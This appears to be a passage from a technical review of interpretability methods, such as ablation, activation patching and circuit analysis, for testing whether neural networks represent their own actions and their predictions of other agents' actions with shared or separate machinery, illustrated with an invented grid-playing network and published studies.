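λ = 2(m − v) ÷ Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the signal unchanged, 0 removes it, and −1 turns it into the signal for the opposite move. Setting this unit to zero gives a dose of −1.5 when the correct move is "left", which is more than a complete reversal, and +1.5 when the correct move is "right", which strengthens the correct signal instead of removing it. Setting the unit to its mean gives a dose of 0 if both moves are equally common. Resampling gives +1 or −1, depending on the correct move in the grid that supplied the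 value.

The marker can shift a unit's average activation, which complicates comparing the two roles. If the researcher replaces the unit with its acting average in both roles, the forecasts suffer from an unusual value as well as from the missing information, and the unit will seem to matter more for predicting than it does. An average over both roles is wrong for each of them. It seems best to use each role's own average and then check the result with optimal constants, also learned separately for each role. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, starts from the mean, adjusts the constant to reduce the network's errors on training examples, and stops when errors on separate validation examples no longer fall. The constants therefore need to be learned on grids that are not used in the final test.

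### Measuring the damage

Because the player starts further above chance when it acts than when it predicts, the researcher can't compare raw losses of accuracy directly. *Normalised damage* corrects for this by expressing a loss as a share of what the network had to lose:

normalised damage = (accuracy before − accuracy after) ÷ (accuracy before − chance)

Removing set P lowers the player's accuracy on its own moves from 90% to 83.5%, so the damage is 6.5 ÷ 65, or 0.10. Its forecasting accuracy falls from 80% to 36%, so the damage there is 44 ÷ 55, or 0.80. The damage from removing the other sets is as follows, with the last row averaged over many random sets of 40 units.

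| Units removed | Own moves | Damage | Forecasts | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late set P | 90% → 83.5% | 0.10 | 80% → 36% | 0.80 |
| Late set G | 90% → 38% | 0.80 | 80% → 74.5% | 0.10 |
| Early set S | 90% → 51% | 0.60 | 80% → 47% | 0.60 |
| Random sets | 90% → 86.75% | 0.05 | 80% → 77.25% | 0.05 |

With 1,200 test grids, sampling error could change each value in the first three rows by up to about 0.05. So removing P harms the player's own moves hardly more than removing 40 random units does, and removing G harms the forecasts hardly more than that either. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation.

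Removing set S damages both abilities equally, while accuracy on the control task only falls from 95% to 93%, a damage of 0.03. These units evidently do more than help the network read squares. But S might contain 20 units that matter only for acting and 20 that matter only for predicting, so the equal damage alone doesn't show that the same units serve both roles. To check, the researcher can remove the units one at a time or in small groups and see whether the removals that harm the player's own moves also harm its forecasts.

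The wrong answers are also worth examining, because a player that can no longer forecast might repeat its own choice. After the removal of P, it would then still be right in about 45% of the grids, a damage of only 0.65 despite the complete loss of its ability to predict. Suppose that the player's overall accuracy of 36% consists of 38% in grids where the agents agree and 34% where they diverge. It can't then be falling back on its own choice, which would be right in 83.5% of the agreeing grids and almost never in the others. If it did fall back on its own choice, P would look like the part that substitutes the other agent's position and goals for the player's own, which would interest simulation theorists.

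Accuracy also registers damage only when a different move gets the highest score. A finer measure is the change in the correct move's *logit*, the network's raw score for that move. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) uses this measure, removing each attention head in turn and recording how much one move's logit changes, but it ignores the direction of the change. A comparison of two roles should record the direction too, because a head could raise the correct move's logit in one role and lower it in the other.

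### How many to remove, and what to compare with

The results for 40 units could be misleading on their own. Suppose the researcher removes the 10, 20, 40 and 80 units with the lowest index. The damage to forecasts is 0.25, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95, and the damage to the player's own moves is 0.02, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.45. At 80 units, the set has begun to include some that serve both roles, so a researcher who tried only this number would report a much weaker separation. Plotting the whole curve keeps the researcher from picking only the most striking point.

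In real networks, some units can matter far more than others. In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) removed blocks of neighbouring units from agents that had learned to balance or swing up a pole. One agent coped with losing up to half of its first layer. Another kept most of its performance after losing almost any 5% of that layer, but failed when that 5% was units 100 to 119 or 270 to 289. Some removals even improved the agents' scores. These agents only act and don't predict others' actions, but a random set of 40 units in the grid player could just as easily include vital ones. The researcher therefore needs to test many random sets and should report the spread of the results.

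A fair random set also has to resemble the chosen one. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) compares four selected attention heads in GPT-2 with four others picked at random, which controls for the number of heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) searched 5,000 random sets of three heads in GPT-2-small and kept the 16 that best matched their chosen three in depth, damage to the task and how much they changed the output. For the grid player, comparing S with a set matched this way would show whether removing S harms both roles because of what its units do or only because the removal greatly disturbs the network.

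### Silencing units in a model of the monkey brain

The closest published experiment removes units from a network that mimics neural recordings from monkeys. In *Selective perturbation of mirror and non-mirror neurons in an in silico model*, Guglielmi, Albertini and colleagues (2026) built a recurrent network, in which units feed back into one another. Each of its 355 units represents one recorded neuron, with 86 in the anterior intraparietal area (AIP), which passes on visual information about objects and others' actions, 106 in the premotor area F5 and 163 in F6, another motor area.

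In the recordings, a tone signaled whether the monkey should grasp an object or keep still. The object was one of three, each needing a different grip. In other trials, the monkey watched a person do the same task. The researchers trained 20 networks from different random starting points so that their units reproduced the neurons' average firing in all 12 conditions (two instructions, three objects and two actors). The correlation between simulated and recorded activity averaged 0.94.

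The input to each unit changes over time according to

τᵢ dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ φ(xⱼ) + external input

where φ(xⱼ) is the firing rate of unit *j* and wᵢⱼ is the strength of its connection to unit *i*. Silencing a unit holds its firing rate at zero throughout, which changes the input to every unit it connects to.

Guglielmi and colleagues sorted the units by area, by whether they excited or inhibited others, and by whether they were mirror units. The non-mirror units represent neurons that changed their firing only when the monkey grasped. A separate classifier used 0.8 seconds of simulated activity after the tone to classify each trial as grasping or keeping still. It was always right when the network was intact. The researchers silenced more and more units of one kind, choosing them at random 50 times at each step, and recorded how the classifier's accuracy fell.

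Among excitatory units in F5 and F6, silencing non-mirror units impaired decoding of the monkey's own actions more than silencing the same number of mirror units. The difference was significant with 8 or more silenced units in F5 and 20 or more in F6. Neither area showed a significant difference for watched actions. In AIP, silencing 16 or more mirror units impaired decoding of watched actions more than silencing the same number of non-mirror units.

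Another classifier predicted whether the monkey or the person was acting. Silencing excitatory units, whether mirror or not, hardly affected it in any area. Silencing inhibitory units in F5 and especially in F6 strongly impaired it. However, inhibitory units also had by far the largest effect on telling grasping from keeping still, in every area and in both conditions. They keep the whole network's activity in check, so silencing them may disrupt all its signals, including the one for who is acting.

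Guglielmi and colleagues also cross-decoded the three objects between grasping and watching. Accuracy was at chance, 33%, in both directions. They conclude that the units' responses to the objects change substantially between conditions. Part of this change could come from the network's design, because it learned separate input weights for grasping and watching, so the same object enters through different connections. The network's close fit to the recordings suggests that the neurons also respond differently.

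### Testing whether the damage differs between roles

The significant result in AIP compares mirror units with non-mirror units only when the monkey watches, so it doesn't show that mirror units there matter more for others' actions than for the monkey's own. Suppose silencing mirror units lowers accuracy by 10 points more than silencing non-mirror units when the monkey watches, and by 5 points more when it acts, with a standard error of 4 for each gap. Only the gap for watching is significant, but the difference between the two gaps is 5 points with a standard error of about 5.7, which could easily be chance.

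The right test is for an *interaction*, which compares the gaps directly. Write M for accuracy after silencing mirror units and N for accuracy after silencing non-mirror units:

interaction = (M − N when watching) − (M − N when acting)

Guglielmi and colleagues calculated this over the whole silencing curve. For excitatory units, it was significant in F5 (p = 5.63 × 10⁻¹⁸) and F6 (p = 0.0017), but not in AIP (p = 0.376). So the claim that the two kinds of unit matter differently for doing and watching is supported in F5 and F6 but not in AIP, although they write in the paper's highlights that mirror units in AIP "preferentially support other-action decoding". They are more careful in the methods section, where they state that the separate comparisons were not meant to test an interaction.

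The tiny p-value for F5 shows that the result doesn't depend on how training started. It leaves open whether other monkeys would show the same result, because all 20 networks imitate the same neurons from three monkeys. The researchers also sorted the neurons using the same recordings that the networks learned to reproduce. A non-mirror unit is one whose neuron responded only when the monkey acted, so it is not surprising if removing it matters more for acting. A stronger test would select units using one part of the recordings and fit the networks to another.

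A more basic limitation, which Guglielmi and colleagues acknowledge, is that the model produces no behaviour. It outputs neither movements nor forecasts, so the effect of damage can be measured only through the classifier's accuracy. To test whether the classifier failed merely because some of its inputs were zero, they zeroed up to 50 units at its input without rerunning the network, and accuracy did not fall. But silencing units in the network also changes the activity of the remaining units, and the classifier was trained only on intact networks, so it might fail because the information is now encoded differently. Training a new classifier on the damaged networks would show whether the information is still there. The "other" condition also involves only watching actions, and the experiment does not measure how well the network predicts an action before it happens.

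### When the rest of the network compensates

The damage can also understate how much a component contributes. Gong and colleagues removed three attention heads that help GPT-2-small complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. Normally, the model gives the right name a logit 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Without the three heads, this margin changed by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensated. Removing all eleven did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

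Researchers call this *self-repair*. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) described it between whole attention layers of language models, even those trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might encourage spare capacity. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it for many individual attention heads, but the repair was incomplete and varied from one input to the next.

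It could create a false separation between the two roles. Suppose that set P in fact helps the player both to act and to predict, but a later attention head makes up for its loss only when the player acts. The damage would again be 0.10 for its own moves and 0.80 for its forecasts, and the researcher would wrongly call P a set of prediction units. Gong and colleagues' method can detect this. It measures each remaining component's effect twice, before and after removal of the chosen set, and ranks components by how much the effect grows:

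growth = effect of removing the component after the set has gone − effect of removing it from the intact network

If removing the later head lowers the intact player's accuracy on its own moves by one point, but by 30 points once P is gone, the head was compensating for the loss of P. In GPT-2-small, this ranking placed a known backup head above another head picked at random 94% of the time. Removing the matched sets of three heads instead of the right ones gave a figure of 40%, no better than guessing. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on the amount of damage.

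There is some disagreement over what the compensating components are. Gong and colleagues describe them as dormant backups that become active after the loss. Ahmad and colleagues argue that they were working all along, against the component that the researcher removed. They asked four language models whether statements were true, located one or two units in each that carried about half of the verdict, and varied the dose of this signal. In the intact Gemma-2-9B, for instance, another unit lowered the margin of the correct verdict by 2.1. As they weakened the main signal and then pushed it past reversal, that unit's effect changed steadily to +3.9. Within the normal range of activations, such effects followed a straight line:

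effect = baseline + γλ

A unit with a negative γ is a *counterweight*. It opposes the signal in proportion to the signal's strength, so it stops opposing when the signal is gone. Of the 81 units and directions the researchers tested, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. The straight line is good evidence against a switch that turns on after damage, at least for these components, which were picked because their weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity. Seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2-small also fit a straight line. With either a counterweight or a switch, the measured damage understates what the removed component does. But a counterweight is part of how the intact network computes its answer, so it would be worth checking the grid player for counterweights in each role before removing anything.

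### Units with several functions

A single unit often contributes to more than one ability. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed units from a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Removing one unit lowered its accuracy by more than 80 points on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, by about 30 points on 6 and 8, and by less than 10 on the rest. Removing another lowered overall accuracy by 25 points but raised it for the digit 5.

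Such units can make separate information look shared. The toy network with the two boxes stored its own agent's estimate *s* and the other agent's estimate *o* in the units u₁ = s + o and u₂ = s − o. If a researcher sets u₁ to zero while both agents think the apple is on the left, both estimates disappear. If the agents disagree, u₁ is already zero, so nothing changes. Removing u₂ erases both estimates when the agents disagree and changes nothing when they agree. Each unit therefore damages both estimates equally, and a researcher who removed units would conclude that the agents share a representation. Removing the *direction* for the other agent, by subtracting *o* from u₁ and adding it to u₂, leaves both units equal to *s*, so only the estimate for the network's own agent remains.

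So the researcher should remove directions from the grid player as well as units. The natural choice is the three-dimensional subspace that separates the four forecasts at layer 12, which the researcher can remove by replacing the activation's component in that subspace with its average. If this damages the forecasts but not the player's own moves, while removing single units damages both, then forecasting and acting share units but use separate subspaces.

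The replacement can also push the network into a state that never occurs naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found such shifts with three common methods of intervention, even where the network's behaviour was as intended. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) distinguishes harmless shifts, in directions that later layers ignore, from pernicious ones, which activate pathways the network never otherwise uses. Nobody knows in advance which kind an intervention will cause in a real network. With ablation the usual danger is general disruption, which would lower performance in both roles and so look like shared machinery. For set S, the small loss on the control task is some evidence against this. The researcher can also compare activations in the layers after the ablation with those from intact runs, and has reason to suspect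 disruption if the two differ much more than intact runs differ from each other.

### Studies that measure one role or remove nothing

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that removes components from an artificial agent or a language model and then measures both its own actions and its predictions of others' actions. Several related studies measure only one of the two. Zhang and colleagues, for example, disrupted components of interacting agents but counted only social actions.

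Ablation studies of language models have mostly tested how well the models answer questions about other minds. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) reports that masking as few as one in 100,000 of a model's weights can severely impair its answers to such questions, while masking random weights has no effect. But most of the models also got worse at MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so the weights probably do something more general. The result held only for models that encode word order in one particular way. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) covers 20 models and compares removing the units most involved in reasoning about beliefs with removing the least active ones. That control is weak because removing inactive units would do little anyway. Removing the selected units also impaired the models' ability to keep track of objects, which suggests that part of what looks like a social ability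 is just keeping track of objects. Neither study measured how the models themselves would act.

Other studies measure both abilities without removing any components. In *S1CogBench* (2026), models play games from psychology experiments and also predict what people chose in them. Qwen earned the highest reward of the open models in a planning game but predicted people's choices worse than a baseline that treats every option as equally likely. In another game, Nox led the open models at both. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models chose best in the condition where the opponent's type was hardest to read from the models' activations. This would make sense if the models picked their actions directly from the history of play. Removing the directions that carry the opponent's type would test this explanation, because the models' choices should hardly change if it is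 right.

*StratFormer* (2026), a small transformer for card games, is suitable for the full experiment. Its four shared layers feed two outputs, one for the player's own action and one for its opponent's, and the options for both are folding, calling and raising. The published ablations remove parts of the *training* method and leave the trained network whole. Each layer has eight attention heads, so testing them one at a time would take only 32 removals. The comparison would still need matched situations, because the network computes its own action on its own turns and predicts the opponent's action on the opponent's turns.

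## Swapping activations between the two roles

*Activation patching* tests more directly than ablation whether the two roles represent a move in the same way. The researcher copies an activation from one run of the network into another and checks whether the output changes as expected from the copied information. Ablation can't show this because it only tests whether a role depends on a component, and a unit may be necessary in both roles while carrying different information in each.

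### Patching within one role

A patch copies an activation from a source run into a receiving run. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a simple example. In the receiving run, a language model reads that an actor will see a student, then completes a second sentence about who will see the student, so the right answer is "actor". The source run is the same except that a linguist replaces the actor. If the copied activation carries the subject of the first sentence, the receiving run should now end in "linguist". The patch works at the subject's position in early layers and at the last position in late ones, so a patch in the wrong place can fail even though the network uses the information.

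In the invented 16-layer grid player, the researcher first patches between two acting runs, at the marker's position. The network would go right in the receiving run, and it goes left in the source run, which uses another grid. The researcher copies only the three-dimensional subspace that separates the four moves and leaves the rest of the 128-number activation unchanged. Over 400 such pairs, the patched network goes left in 85% of cases, compared with 5% when the researcher copies a random three-dimensional subspace from the same source runs. The 15% of within-role patches that fail may do so because later attention heads recompute the move from the grid squares.

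### Copying a forecast into an action

In *cross-role patching*, the source run is in one role and the receiving run in the other. The source run now forecasts that the other agent will go left, and in the receiving run the network would itself go right. The researcher copies the part of the activation that carries the forecast, after correcting for the difference between the two roles' averages, and counts how often the network goes left. The result needs the same kind of correction as cross-decoding:

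patching ratio = (cross-role rate − unrelated rate) ÷ (within-role rate − unrelated rate)

Suppose the within-role and unrelated rates are 85% and 5% at both layers. At layer 6, cross-role patches make the network turn left in 69% of cases, so the ratio is (69 − 5)/(85 − 5), or 0.80. At layer 12, they make it turn left in 13% of cases, so the ratio is (13 − 5)/(85 − 5), or 0.10, though given sampling error it could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.15. These ratios match the ones from the probes, but they could have differed, because a probe can also read information that the network ignores. The layers after layer 6 evidently respond to a forecast of "left" much as they respond to the network's own "left", while the layers after layer 12 hardly respond to the forecast.

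Removing units could not have shown this, as the toy network with the two boxes illustrated. A cross-role patch works only if the layers that produce the network's own move can use activations copied from its forecast. Its success is also harder to explain by general disruption, because a disrupted network could make any of three wrong moves, and we would have no particular reason to expect it to go left.

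The researcher does have to choose the pairs so that "left" has only one explanation. In the receiving grid, let the network's own best move be right and the other agent's be up. In the source grid, let the forecast be left and the network's own best move be down. Each of the four outputs then points to a different explanation:

| Output after the patch | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Left | The network used the copied forecast as its own move |
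| Right | The patch had no effect |
| Down | The patch carried the network's own move from the source grid |
| Up | The patch carried the role, so the network forecast the other agent's move in the receiving grid |

This is also why the researcher shouldn't copy all 128 numbers. A full copy includes the role, so the later layers could finish the forecast and output "left" even if the two roles shared no code. A full copy made after the last layer would succeed every time.

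Failed patches are harder to interpret than successful ones. *STAGE* (2026) describes a preliminary test on OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. A probe could read information about the target from the activations. But when the researchers copied in activations from runs with a different target, the robot's action moved toward the action for that target in only 37 of 100 cases. On average, the patch moved it slightly farther away. Okcu and colleagues had similar trouble changing an agent's moves with small edits. Both experiments stayed within the acting role, so different codes for self and other cannot explain the failures. If within-role patches flipped only 8% of the grid player's moves, we could learn almost nothing from a cross-role rate of 6%.

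Patching in the opposite direction, from acting into predicting, is also useful. If the network predicts another agent's move by first working out its own and then adjusting it for the other agent's goal, copying activations for a different move of its own into a predicting run could change the prediction, while copying activations for a prediction into an acting run might do nothing.

Even a high ratio in both directions shows only that later layers can use information from both roles, which could still come from two separate path-finders. The shared output causes a related problem. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes it for two tasks that both end in "yes" or "no", where components that help with both may combine evidence in the same way or only process the answer in the same way. If the invented player's training had included a marker that dictates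 a move, the researcher could also take activations from those runs. If "left" from a dictated move works as well as "left" from a forecast, layer 6 probably holds an answer ready for output, regardless of how it was produced.

### Learning which subspace to swap

So far, the researcher has found the subspace by averaging activations for each move. This can miss the directions the network uses, and copying individual units can be worse. In the toy network, u₁ = s + o and u₂ = s − o, where *s* is the estimate for the network's own agent and *o* the estimate for the other. In the receiving run, both agents think the apple is on the left, so u₁ = −2 and u₂ = 0. In the source run, only the other agent has seen it move to the right, so u₁ = 0 and u₂ = −2. Copying u₁ alone sets both units to 0, which leaves neither agent with an estimate. Copying u₂ alone gives s = −2 and o = 0. To change only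 the other agent's estimate, the researcher has to rotate the two units into the coordinates *s* and *o*, copy *o*, and rotate back.

*Distributed alignment search*, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, finds such a rotation by training. The researcher first writes down a small causal model of the task. For the grid player, it might have one intermediate variable, the chosen move, which depends on the grid and determines the output. The search then works as follows:

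1. Pick a layer and a number of dimensions, *k*.
2. Start with a random rotation R of the 128 numbers.
3. Rotate the activations from both runs, replace the first *k* numbers of the receiving run with those of the source run, rotate back, and finish the run.
4. Compare the output with what the causal model gives when the same variable is swapped, and adjust R to reduce the error. The network's own weights stay fixed.

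In symbols, the new activation is

Rᵀ [first k numbers of R × source; remaining 128 − k numbers of R × receiving]

The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network and the causal model give the same output. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for every variable means that all the swaps have the same effect in both. In the original method, the researcher finds *k* by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces this with a mask, which is learned along with the rotation. The mask's values, between 0 and 1, determine how much of each coordinate to swap.

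Without the rotation, we can miss a variable that is there. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses networks that see two pairs of objects and judge whether both pairs match or both differ. The obvious procedure is to compare the objects within each pair and then compare the two results. Earlier work had found no groups of units that served as these intermediate results, but rotating the activations of a hidden layer revealed variables that did.

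A perfect score doesn't guarantee that the subspace holds a single variable, though. *Finding Alignments* reports a perfect match for a variable that records whether one word entails another, but the researchers could break that representation down into parts that identified the individual words. Likewise, a subspace that seems to hold the grid player's move might instead hold the direction to the apple and the position of the nearest wall.

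Geiger and colleagues also ask how flexible the mapping between network and causal model may be, since a loose enough mapping could make almost any system appear to perform almost any computation. The same worry applies to the rotation used to compare the two roles. If the researcher learns one rotation for acting and another for predicting, high scores show only that each role represents its move somewhere. A better test is to learn the rotation from acting runs, fix it, and then use it to copy forecasts.

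### Patches that activate an unused pathway

The search can also find a subspace that controls the output when patched but that the network doesn't normally use for this purpose. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion. The patch makes the network behave as if a feature had changed, but it does so by activating a dormant pathway, using a subspace that is causally disconnected from the output.

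An invented example with two numbers shows how. The first, *a*, is +1 when the forecast is "left" and −1 when it is "right", but no later layer uses *a* to choose the network's own move. The second, *b*, would make the network go left if it were 1, but it is always 0 in normal runs. The source run is therefore (1, 0) and the receiving run is (−1, 0). Copying *a* alone gives (1, 0), and the network still goes right. Copying *b* alone changes nothing, because *b* is 0 in both runs.

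Now the researcher copies the activation along the diagonal halfway between *a* and *b*. The runs differ by (2, 0), which has a diagonal component of (1, 1), so the receiving run becomes (0, 1). With *b* at 1, the network goes left. The diagonal contains information about the forecast, and changing it changes the move, but no normal run connects the forecast to the move.

A search trained directly on cross-role pairs is especially likely to produce this illusion, because training rewards any direction that turns a forecast of "left" into a step to the left. Learning the rotation within the acting role avoids rewarding such directions, but the illusion can also occur within one role. To check for it, the researcher can split the learned subspace into the part that later layers use in normal runs and the part they don't. If patching the first part alone does nothing, the original success was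 probably an illusion. Makelov and colleagues ask for this kind of additional evidence, though they don't reject subspace patching altogether.

A more ordinary problem is that two subspaces may not be quite perpendicular. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) shows that changing a network's activation along one direction alters the readings along others in proportion to the cosine of the angle between them. At 84°, the cosine is about 0.10. The small effect of cross-role patches at layer 12 could therefore come from a slight overlap between two otherwise separate codes. In the paper's language model, features were least perpendicular when training included no penalty for overlap, so researchers should expect some spillover in ordinary networks.

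### Running one role on the other role's circuit

Researchers can also use patching to find which connections a network needs. An *edge* is a connection from the output of one component to the input of another, and a *circuit* is a set of components and edges that carries out a task largely by itself. To compare the two roles, a researcher can find a circuit for each and count the components and edges they share.

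*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared the circuits GPT-2-Medium uses for two language tasks: completing sentences about Mary and John, and answering questions about the colours of objects. The two circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads. That count alone could be misleading, but causal interventions also indicated that the circuits followed largely the same process.

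*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) shows that a circuit can overlap heavily with a known one and still fail to reproduce the network's behavior. A circuit's *faithfulness* is the share of the full network's performance that it retains when the rest of the network no longer carries information about the input. The researchers used a fast approximation to patching to find circuits, then looked for the smallest one that contained at least 90% of the components in a circuit worked out by hand. The resulting circuit for the Mary and John sentences had a faithfulness of 0%. The one for a task in which the model has to complete a year so that it is later than one mentioned before had a faithfulness of 51%. In a grammar task, one circuit of about 250 edges performed poorly and another performed well, even though the first overlapped more with the circuit found by full patching.

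A few missing edges can evidently disable a circuit. A shared edge may also carry different information in each task, because the same head can bring the apple's position to the marker in one role and the pear's in the other. A more direct test is to run one role on the other's circuit. In the invented player, suppose the acting and predicting circuits have 300 edges each and share 240. The researcher keeps only the acting circuit, replaces everything else with values from other grids, and asks for forecasts:

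cross-role faithfulness = (forecast accuracy on the acting circuit − chance) ÷ (forecast accuracy of the full network − chance)

If the acting circuit forecasts correctly in 69% of grids, its cross-role faithfulness is 44/55, or 0.80. But if the 60 missing edges include the one that brings the other agent's position to the marker, accuracy could fall to 25% and faithfulness to 0, even though the overlap is 80% in both cases. In the second case, the researcher can add edges from the predicting circuit one at a time. If one or two edges restore the forecasts, the roles may well share a path-finder that needs a different starting point for each agent, as the simulation view would predict.

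Two comparisons help to interpret the overlap. The circuit for naming the contents of a square shows how much of the overlap comes from reading the grid. Circuits for two versions of the same role show the most overlap to expect, since changing the prompt can change a circuit even when the task stays the same. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* cites earlier work in which a model reused the Mary and John circuit for reworded prompts, but with additional input edges.

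### Separate beliefs about two interacting agents

In the closest experiment on networks that model more than one agent, *Beliefs in Feedback* (2026), Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the behaviour of two artificial agents that respond to each other's actions. Each agent has a hidden state that changes over time and influences what it does. An ideal observer can use the actions so far to calculate the probability of each possible state. This set of probabilities is the observer's *belief*.

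Because the two agents constantly affect each other, the observer would seem to need a joint belief about every combination of their states. Suppose the first agent has three hidden states and the second has two. The observer must also track which of two actions the second agent took last, because the first agent responds to it next. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. Their probabilities must add up to 1, so 11 numbers specify the joint belief.

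Ehrlich and colleagues prove that separate beliefs are enough if the agents' states start out independent and the observer sees both agents' actions. Each action is evidence about the agent that took it, so an observer who knows both actions can update each belief separately. The belief about the first agent takes 3 − 1 = 2 numbers, and the belief about the second agent's state and action takes 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. The total is 5, compared with 11 for a joint belief, and the difference grows quickly. With three agents in a larger version of the task, the separate beliefs need 24 numbers and the joint one needs 728.

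The transformers appeared to use the economical format, even though their residual stream of 120 numbers had plenty of room for the 11 numbers of the joint belief in the two-agent task. Linear probes on the last layer recovered the ideal beliefs about each agent with an R² of at least 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit.

Ehrlich and colleagues then patched one belief at a time. They fitted a linear map from the two ideal beliefs to the activations, which showed how the network writes each belief into the stream. Next they replaced the belief about one agent with a belief about the same agent from another sequence, and compared the transformer's prediction with what an ideal observer would predict from the new pair of beliefs. Let D be a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler divergence):

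gap closed = 1 − D(patched prediction, target) ÷ D(unpatched prediction, target)

Patching closed about 98% of the gap between the unpatched prediction and the target. A gap of 0.50, for example, would shrink to 0.01. Partial patches produced intermediate predictions, as expected if the output depends smoothly on the belief.

An accurate probe is a poor guide to where to intervene. Patching worked much less well when the researchers ran their probes in reverse, because the probes sometimes relied on directions that correlated with the belief but had little effect on the output. The two beliefs' subspaces were separate but not perpendicular. Depending on the setup, between 13% and 58% of one agent's subspace lay within the subspaces for the others. Removing this overlap from the patches usually changed the results by only a few points.

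The researchers got the 98% figure by editing the stream after the last layer, where only a normalisation step and the output weights remain. The result shows that the output depends on these directions, but not how earlier layers calculate the beliefs or whether they use the same components for both agents.

Patching also failed for some processes. When one of the two agents was a type called the simple nonunifilar source, patches closed 74% and 90% of the gap for the two agents in one arrangement. In the reverse arrangement, they closed 69% of the gap for one agent but made the prediction 41% worse than no patch for the other. Ehrlich and colleagues don't know why. Removing the overlap changed the −41% to +14%, so interference explains part of that failure, but the patch still mostly failed.

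The separate format also depends on the observer seeing both agents' actions. In another experiment, an ideal observer needed about 8 dimensions when it could see both agents' actions but about 22 when one agent's actions were hidden, because the beliefs about the two agents become entangled. In the transformers, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in activations also rose, from 16 to about 27 on average. The invented grid player sees the whole board, but agents outside such games often have to predict others without seeing everything those others respond to.

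Finding two belief subspaces also doesn't show that there are two agents. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any process with two output streams can be written as two agents responding to each other, including a novelist's odd-numbered and even-numbered words. Such a description may be useful to a network if it takes fewer dimensions, even when it corresponds to nothing in the world.

The main limitation for comparing acting with predicting is that the transformer predicts both agents and controls neither, so both subspaces belong to the predicting role. The experiment shows that a network can represent two other agents separately, which makes it more plausible that a network could represent itself separately from others in the same way. The experiment doesn't test this, and an agent that acts might learn something different because it has access to its own goal and doesn't need to infer it.

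The setup would be easy to extend. Ehrlich and colleagues also trained transformers on two agents of the same type, each with three hidden states. A researcher could let a transformer's output determine one agent's actions, train the transformer further for reward, and then copy its belief about the other agent into the subspace for the agent it controls.

### What characters in stories believe

Work on language models has mostly looked at beliefs about facts. In an early study, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B stories about characters' beliefs. In one, a barista named Noor fills a jug with oat milk, a colleague replaces it with almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. They trained probes on individual attention heads to detect whether a statement about the milk was true and whether Noor believed it. Probes on many heads could distinguish true statements from false ones.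 For Noor's belief, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

They then looked for a direction that marks a statement as believed by the character but false, and added it to the most informative heads. Adding a fixed direction like this is called steering, whereas patching copies an activation from another run. Steering raised Mistral's accuracy from 33% to 66% in stories where the character was mistaken, while random directions left it at 33%. It lowered accuracy from 95% to 85% in stories where the character was right. The share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly still rose from 31% to 58%, so the model didn't merely switch to a different default answer.

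The evidence is weaker for DeepSeek-7B, the other model tested. Steering raised its accuracy on mistaken characters from 47% to 74% but lowered it on the others from 73% to 63%. The share of cases where it got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%, which looks more like a change in its default answer than a better ability to tell the two kinds of character apart.

Zhu and colleagues describe the two kinds of belief as those of "self and others", but the "self" is an all-knowing reader of the story, and the probe's label is whether the statement is true. The model makes no choice of its own. One task asks what the character will do, which this report still counts as a prediction about someone else. On that task, the direction found with questions about belief raised Mistral's accuracy from 30% to 40% when the character was mistaken.

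*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) used patching to trace how a model arrives at such answers. In its stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model must say what one of them believes a container holds. The experiments mainly used Llama-3-70B, each with 80 stories that the model already answered correctly.

Their clearest experiment copies the activation at the last position before the answer from one story into another. The receiving story contains coffee and beer, and the right answer is coffee. The source story has the characters and containers in the opposite order and different drinks, and its answer is tea. When the researchers patched after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they patched between layers 34 and 52, it consistently answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. At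 those layers, the activation evidently contains something like "the drink mentioned first" rather than the name of a drink, and the model looks this up in the receiving story.

Prakash and colleagues call this a *lookback*. The model marks each character, container and drink by its order in the story, and stores copies of the character and container marks with their drink. When asked what a character believes, the model finds the matching marks, then the drink's position, and finally its name. The researchers found the first marks in layers 20 to 34 and the copies stored with the drinks in layers 33 to 38.

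A cross-role patch could produce the same kind of result. At an early layer, the grid player's forecast might contain "toward the nearest pear" instead of "left". Copying that activation into an acting run would send the player toward the nearest pear in the *receiving* grid. If a researcher counted only moves to the left, they would record a failure, even though the network had used information from a forecast to choose its own action. In each pair, the copied move should therefore also differ from the move that the copied goal would produce.

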